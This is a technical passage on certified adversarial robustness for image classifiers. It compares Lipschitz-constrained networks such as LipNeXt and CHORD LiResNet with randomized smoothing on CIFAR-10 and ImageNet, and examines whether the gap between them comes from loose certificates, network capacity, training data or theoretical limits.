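Few ℓ2 attack results on ImageNet are available for comparison, because papers usually test ImageNet models with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) does this even though it uses both norms on CIFAR-10. One older reference point is a ResNet-50 that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained against ℓ2 attacks of radius 3 and released with their *robustness* library. Its accuracy is about 58% on clean images and about 51% under PGD at radius 1.

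The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for that radius has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. The gap of about 28 points between empirical and certified accuracy is a slight overestimate, because PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues put the usual difference in accuracy between the two attacks at about one point. ResNet-50 has only about 25 million parameters, so a shortage of parameters alone cannot explain LipNeXt's lower accuracy.

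### The gap to randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also certifies robustness, but with a different kind of certificate. On CIFAR-10, the best smoothing results that Hu and colleagues collected exceed CHORD LiResNet's certified accuracy by 5 to 13 points at radii from 0.25 to 1.

The best smoothing method depends on the radius. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) leads at 0.25 and 0.5. Its method uses a diffusion model to remove the added noise from each copy before classifying it. At a radius of 1, it certifies 35.5%, almost the same as CHORD LiResNet's 35.1%, while a method that combines several networks leads with 39.8%. CHORD LiResNet beats the original 2019 version of smoothing at every radius, by 8.5 to 13.1 points.

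Those smoothing results date from 2022 or earlier. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024), Chen, Dong and colleagues used a diffusion model as the classifier and certified more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 and more than 70% at 0.5. LipNeXt has narrowed the gap by raising the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-margin classifiers to an estimated 72% at 0.25, still about eight points behind smoothing.

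On ImageNet the difference is much larger. At a radius of 1, Carlini and colleagues reached about 54% certified accuracy, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. Part of this lead comes from outside data, since their classifier was first trained on a much larger collection of images, while LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet. Smoothing can use such a classifier unchanged, whereas a Lipschitz model has to be trained under its constraint from the start.

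A smoothing certificate also has some chance of being wrong, typically up to 0.1%, but this matters little compared with the gaps above.

The number of test images matters more. According to Hu and colleagues, most smoothing evaluations use 1,000 images or fewer, and on ImageNet often 500. With 500 images, a result of 54% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. LipNeXt's 22.4% was measured on all 50,000 validation images, so its margin is about 0.4 points. Sampling error could account for much of smoothing's 4.7-point lead on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1, but not for its 32-point lead on ImageNet.

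### Are the certificates too loose?

Within one model, the gap between certified accuracy and empirical robustness is almost by definition due to loose certificates, except for any part due to weakness in the attack. The table divides CHORD LiResNet's CIFAR-10 results into four groups, in percent.

| Radius | Wrong without an attack | Wrong under attack | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
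| 36/255 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 78.1 |
| 72/255 | 13.0 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 66.6 |
| 108/255 | 13.0 | 17.4 | 16.1 | 53.5 |

A perfect method of certifying this network could move only the undecided images into the last column. That would add at most 4.2 points at 36/255, less than a third of what the network loses by misclassifying unperturbed images, and at most 16.1 points at 108/255.

Some of the slack remains even when every layer preserves length. In LiResNet and BRONet, the first layer maps the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to a feature map of 131,072 values. The Lipschitz bound allows for changes in any direction in this larger space, but changes to the image can produce only some of them. If the scores are most sensitive to changes that the image cannot produce, they change more slowly than the bound permits.

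Activations also contribute to the gap. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023), Klas Leino argued that piecewise-linear networks have difficulty producing tight certificates. ReLU, MinMax and absolute-value networks are all piecewise linear, at least up to their final pooling. With two classes, an exact certificate needs a score that equals the distance to the decision boundary. Near a corner of the boundary, points at equal distance from the corner lie on an arc, which a piecewise-linear network can only approximate with straight segments.

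For example, suppose a network in two dimensions represents the distance from a point by taking the largest of k linear functions, each with slope 1, whose directions are evenly spaced around a circle. Halfway between two neighboring directions, the score rises at only cos(π/k) times the permitted rate.

| Linear pieces | Share of the true radius certified in the worst direction |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
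| 4 | 71% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 16 | 98% |

With three pieces, the certified radius is only half the true radius, a shortfall similar to BRONet-M's. More pieces fix the problem in two dimensions, but the number needed to cover every direction grows exponentially with the dimension. Leino concluded that tight certificates need more capacity than a robust boundary does. He warned that the added capacity could worsen generalization and suggested smooth activations instead.

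Results for the ℓ∞ norm show that tight certificates do not guarantee high certified accuracy. Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the range of values that each unit can take, and trains the network to keep these ranges narrow. Lai and colleagues list an IBP network that classifies 35.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at 8/255 and certifies 35.3%, so its certificates are nearly tight. But training the network to be easy to certify also made it a poor classifier, with a clean accuracy of only 48.9%. Its accuracy under attack is 38 points below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with adversarial training.

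Randomized smoothing is further evidence that the gap is not caused by using a global Lipschitz bound. A smoothed classifier also has a global bound, set by the noise level, yet it certifies far more ImageNet images than LipNeXt does. Functions with a global bound can therefore do much better than the ones current Lipschitz networks learn.

### Do the networks lack capacity?

Hu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to limited capacity, and cite *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke. The theorem in that paper concerns data whose labels contain some random noise. If a model with p parameters fits n examples of d numbers each, including part of the noise, its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of

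√(nd/p),

on a scale where the inputs have length of about 1. Fitting n labels at all takes only about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. BRONet-L is below that figure with 68 million parameters, and the larger LipNeXt models are above it with 256 million and 512 million. These counts alone are not enough to conclude that networks have only just become large enough.

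That conclusion would require much more smoothness than the usual certificates need. The nd parameter count applies to functions that change gradually over distances comparable to the spread of the whole dataset. CIFAR-10 images lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 14 from their average, roughly 100 times the radius 36/255. A score that rises from −1 to 1 between two classes, with that radius on each side of the decision boundary, can have a Lipschitz constant of about 99 on the theorem's scale. Setting √(nd/p) to 99 gives about 16,000 parameters, and the same calculation for a radius of 1 gives about 800,000.

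This rough estimate treats CIFAR-10 as if it met the theorem's assumptions and omits a small constant factor that would lower both numbers further. The theorem gives only a minimum size, so it does not guarantee that networks of this size are sufficient. But it does not explain why networks with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters fall short.

Networks with this many parameters can be much more robust when trained adversarially. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 93.11% clean accuracy and 71.59% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. CHORD LiResNet has 83 million parameters but lower clean accuracy, even though it was trained for much smaller perturbations.

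A Lipschitz constraint probably makes each parameter less useful. Orthogonal layers cannot amplify one feature and suppress another, so the network has fewer ways to respond to an image than an unconstrained network of the same size. On CIFAR-10, earlier Lipschitz networks underfit their training images, and on ImageNet, LipNeXt kept improving as it grew wider. Limited capacity is therefore an obstacle in practice, especially on ImageNet, even though the theorem does not require such large networks.

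### Do they lack data?

For the largest models on CIFAR-10, a shortage of data explains more of the gap than a shortage of parameters. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network could certify almost every training image, so its difficulty was generalizing to new images. Certified accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of real images, so closing a large gap by adding real images takes many more of them.

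Adversarial training has used much more generated data. Bartoldson and colleagues report that their best model trained on 300 million different generated images, while LipNeXt used a generated set of 4 million for CIFAR-10.

More images might not help existing Lipschitz networks. The small networks that Altstidl and colleagues tested gained little beyond one million images, though a larger network may benefit from more. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, for adversarial training with high-quality generated images, the numbers of parameters and images should grow at about the same rate. Their 79-million-parameter network beat an earlier 267-million-parameter network by about one point with the same amount of computation, because it trained on more images.

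No one has published a similar scaling law for certified training. The record-holding CIFAR-10 models have grown from 83 million parameters to 512 million while using the same generated images, so LipNeXt may now be too large for its data. Training it on 50 million or 100 million generated images would test this.

Data may also affect how tight the certificates are. CHORD LiResNet, which uses generated images, has 16.1% of the test set undecided at 108/255, compared with 22.2% for BRONet-M, which does not use them. The two networks also differ in size, layers and loss, so the comparison is only suggestive.

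### Does any theorem force the gap?

If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, no classifier can be both correct and robust at radius ε on both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these distances in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). On CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of training images with different labels was about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, almost seven times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

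This result alone does not settle the ℓ2 case, because it guarantees an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.21, while a radius of 36/255 requires 0.28. In practice, two photographs that differ by 0.21 in one value also differ in many others. Two CIFAR-10 images within 0.28 of each other would differ by at most about 1.3 levels per color value on average, making them near duplicates.

Prach and Lampert's network gives stronger evidence that the classes are well separated at all the usual radii, at least on the training set. It certified almost every training image at a radius of 1. Two images with different labels can both be certified at that radius only if they are at least 2 apart, so almost every training image must be at least 2 away from any certified image of another class.

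If the classes are at least 2ε apart, a Lipschitz classifier can certify every image at radius ε. For each class i, let the score be

F_i(x) = max(0, 2ε − distance from x to the nearest image of class i).

An image of class i gets a score of 2ε for its own class and 0 for the others. Each score is 1-Lipschitz, so a perturbation shorter than ε leaves the correct score above ε and the others below it. For two classes, Béthune and colleagues' result extends this to essentially any boundary.

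Theory also poses no clear obstacle to a network representing these scores. Because 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function, ten of them, one for each CIFAR-10 class, could approximate the scores above as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent proof for a single network that produces all the scores together.

These results don't provide a way to find a good classifier from 50,000 examples. The formula for F_i requires the distance to every possible image of a class. Computed from only the training images, the formula gives a nearest-neighbor classifier, which compares pixels and recognizes new CIFAR-10 photographs poorly. The theorems rule out a mathematical barrier for well-separated classes, but they don't establish how much data and computation learning would require.

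The argument is weaker on ImageNet, where labels can be ambiguous and two nearly identical pictures may have different labels. Such images put some upper limit on certified accuracy, but smoothing reaches 54% at a radius of 1, so the limit is far above LipNeXt's 22.4%.
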